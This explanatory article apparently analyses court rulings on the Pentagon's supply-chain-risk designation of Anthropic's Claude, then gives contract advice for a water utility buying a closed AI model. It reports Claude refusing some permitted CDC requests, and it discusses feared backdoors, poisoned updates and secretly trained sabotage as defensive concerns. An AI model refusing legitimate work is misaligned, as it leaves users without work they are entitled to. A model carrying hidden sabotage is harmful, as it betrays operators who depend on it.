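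A water utility can't exclude anyone under this law, which is for federal agencies, but its engineers could still use the four elements as a checklist when asking a vendor who can change the product, how, and when.

### Anthropic's account of what it could change

Anthropic's evidence came mainly from a written declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs its public sector business. Ramasamy said that Claude doesn't change by itself on the department's systems, and that Anthropic can't access or alter it there and has no kill switch to shut it down. Anthropic also can't see what the department's staff type. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores, and the program that produces them can't block anything.

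To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model and supply it as a complete replacement. The cloud providers and the department test the new model before anyone uses it for real work. They give it prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with earlier results and with people's answers. Anthropic responds to their feedback but doesn't run or supervise the tests.

According to Ramasamy, the bans on surveillance and autonomous weapons were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and couldn't directly see whether the department was complying.

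Anthropic, Ramasamy's employer, had a lot to gain from this account, but the government was in a good position to contradict it and offered no evidence that it was wrong. So it is fairly safe to accept that Anthropic couldn't interfere with Claude during an operation. The account is weaker evidence of what Anthropic could do before delivery, because a static model can still contain a backdoor and the department's tests had the same limits as any other acceptance test.

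### What the government was worried about

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, set out the department's case in a four-page memo on 2 March. He warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, that new data from Anthropic could make Claude less accurate, and that Claude might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

The government's argument changed during the litigation. On 17 March Michael called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, he discussed only the risk from updates. The government's lawyers eventually told Lin that the danger was a future version that Anthropic had poisoned, and that real-time access was not the department's "true concern".

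Lin saw these changes as a sign that the department had decided first and looked for reasons later. The department may also have made a technical mistake and kept the part of its argument that the mistake did not affect. That part is reasonable, since the department does not see how Anthropic trains each version. But this is also true of other closed models, and the government conceded that Claude's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI.

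The government therefore argued that it couldn't trust this particular vendor, and pointed to three incidents:

- In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. The CDC was using the commercial version, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix the problem.
- Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time to request an exception to either ban.
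- An Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation when talking to one of the department's software suppliers. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) notes that press reports in the court record identify this as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Amodei told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection.

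None of these involved sabotage. But a commander can't easily phone a supplier for permission during an operation, even if the supplier means well. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, supported the government on similar grounds, arguing that a vendor's power to withhold or alter important technology can be a risk even if the vendor doesn't intend sabotage (summarised in its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*).

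### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin applied § 3252, an older law with a narrower definition. The definition covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, "or otherwise subvert" it. Lin concluded that Congress had aimed the definition at covert acts and hacking, not at a company that openly insists on contract terms.

She found nothing in the record to explain why Anthropic's stubbornness in negotiations made sabotage likely. Many companies that sell technology to the military could hide something in an update. She also wrote that the department could have removed Claude through ordinary purchasing rules, with Anthropic's cooperation.

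The department had also made procedural mistakes. Its own rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic. He said a reorganisation had given that job to his office. Hegseth declared that no less intrusive measure was available, but the record doesn't show which ones the department considered. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

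Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She rejected a separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also said the department could choose another AI supplier. Anthropic agreed, writing in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that it had never challenged the department's right to pick its contractors.

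### The majority and the dissent in Washington

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read § 4713 much more broadly. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis from a technology trade association, quotes the majority's definitions, neither of which requires a bad motive: to "manipulate" a product is to skilfully arrange, operate or control it, and to "deny" is to decline to grant or allow something.

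Katsas then applied these definitions to how Anthropic trains Claude. The company has stopped Claude from helping to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and trains it to follow a "constitution", a set of general principles such as balancing helpfulness against avoiding harm. The majority held that Anthropic thereby deliberately controls the product's design and denies the user certain functions. Katsas called such manipulation a "certainty", though he saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions".

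The majority also relied on Claude's past refusals and the questions about the overseas operation, which had left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. By then the government no longer argued that Anthropic could control Claude after deployment. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

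National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the majority rejected the remaining objections. The majority found that Hegseth could choose a "clean break" over a slow and uncertain review of every system that used Claude, and that the department could notify Anthropic after acting because it had a legitimate need to move quickly. It also found that the department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public statements, since the two had worked together for years while Anthropic was making those statements.

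Katsas ended by saying that an overly restricted model might fail during a military operation, and an unrestricted one might invent targets for lethal force. He concluded that the president and the secretary, not the courts or Anthropic, had to weigh these dangers.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that the phrase "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that includes sabotage and maliciously adding functions, so it should cover only similar acts. She also argued from the law's history that Congress was concerned about "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a supply-chain risk if it is willing and able to enforce restrictions the department considers unreasonable.

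The majority has a good argument from the wording. Congress wrote "adversary" in the older law and "any person" in the newer one, which suggests that it wanted the newer one to apply more broadly. But Henderson's concern about the consequences is hard to dismiss. National Law Review points out that the government could now designate a company that can send out updates or cut off its online software when a customer doesn't pay.

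The majority's reading also does little to distinguish Anthropic from its competitors. OpenAI's later agreement with the Pentagon lets it keep updating its safeguards on a classified network, which arguably gives it more control after delivery than Anthropic had. If almost any AI vendor can meet the definition, exclusions are limited mainly by the requirements that they be necessary and that no lesser measure would suffice. The majority largely deferred to Hegseth on both requirements.

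The two rulings can both be right about what the laws mean, because the laws are worded differently. Their explanations of why the government acted are much harder to reconcile. Lin attributed the action to Anthropic's public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit attributed it to the company's refusal to accept a contract term.

Michael gave the contract terms as the reason in a television interview on 20 November, though by then he knew which explanation had prevailed in Washington. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him saying that Anthropic's terms prohibited weapons development, but RedState, which welcomed the ruling, reports that Anthropic allowed weapons development.

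### Disclosed restrictions and hidden sabotage

The evidence in both courts was about restrictions that Anthropic had disclosed. The two bans were in its terms, and Anthropic had told the department about them again in months of emails. Nobody produced a backdoor, a secret function or a poisoned version of Claude. Michael's memo mentioned hidden backdoors only as a possibility, and Lin found no explanation in the record of how they would work. The D.C. Circuit didn't find any hidden sabotage either, but it held that the law doesn't require any.

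The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude is not a known case of a vendor sabotaging a closed model, though a contractor that reads only the words "supply-chain risk" could easily assume it is.

But a customer can know that restrictions exist and still not know what the model will do:

| Kind of restriction | What the customer knows | What the customer can do |
|---|---|---|
| The contract forbids a use, but the model can still do it | The exact wording | Negotiate, or choose another vendor |
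| The vendor trains the model to refuse some requests and discloses this in general terms | That refusals will happen, but not every request that will cause one | Test the intended tasks and ask for changes |
| The vendor secretly trains the model to fail or misbehave | Nothing | Scan, test and monitor the model, though none of these is conclusive |

According to Anthropic, the two bans belong in the first row. The CDC's problem belongs in the second row and is the best evidence for the department's worry that Claude might refuse a legitimate request at a bad moment. A principle such as avoiding harm doesn't specify which questions it will affect, and the vendor may not be able to list them.

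The pump utility could have a similar problem without any politics. Suppose the vendor discloses that the model gives no prediction when sensor readings look unreliable, which is a sensible safeguard. The engineers may still not learn which readings count as unreliable until a storm disturbs half the sensors and the model stops making predictions just when the pumps are working hardest.

### What to put in the contract

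The utility should ask the vendor to list every use the contract forbids, every situation in which the model is designed to withhold an answer, and every function that can contact outside systems, and to promise that the list is complete. If the engineers later find an undisclosed restriction, the vendor has broken the contract, and nobody has to prove that it meant harm.

The contract should specify who decides whether an unusual use is allowed, and how quickly. The model should keep working in the meantime. Otherwise the engineers could have to call the vendor during a flood, much as the department feared it would have to call Anthropic.

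A closed model can be static in practice even if the vendor hasn't promised to keep it that way. The utility should get that promise in the contract, along with the hashes of the approved weights, runtime and settings. The contract should also rule out remote switches, expiry dates and licence checks that can stop the model. If the utility doesn't pay its bill, the vendor can withhold future versions or go to court, but it shouldn't be able to turn off the pump alarms.

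The acceptance tests should cover refusals as well as wrong answers. The engineers can list the tasks they need and try each one on the exact version they will use. The CDC, for example, was using a commercial model and would have learned little about it from successful tests of Claude Gov. The utility should have the right to reject the product if it refuses a listed task, and the vendor should have a deadline for fixing the problem.

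The terms for updates need the most care, because the government's remaining technical argument was about future versions. To give its engineers time to test, the utility should decide when to install an update, and the vendor should support the old version for perhaps a year. The vendor should also describe what has changed, including any new restrictions, and supply security fixes for the runtime separately, so that the utility can get them without accepting new weights.

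The utility also needs a plan for switching suppliers, because a customer can come to depend on a product faster than it can replace it. The department allowed 180 days to remove Claude, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

Contractors had less control over how they stopped using Claude, because they had to work out whether it was inside tools they had bought from other companies. National Law Review says it is uncertain whether the ban covers accounting or personnel software that only indirectly supports a government contract. Its article *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to look for indirect uses of Anthropic's technology and to check carefully what they certify. Trade associations told Lin that some companies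 had already lost contracts or had to redesign their products.

The pump vendor could face the same problem if its product contains another company's model. The bill of materials should name that model, and the contract should require the vendor to warn the utility before replacing it. If either side ends the agreement, the vendor should provide support for at least six months, and the utility should be able to keep running its last approved version until a replacement has passed its tests. Operators should practise inspecting the pumps by hand once or twice a year, in case they have to switch the model off before a replacement is ready.
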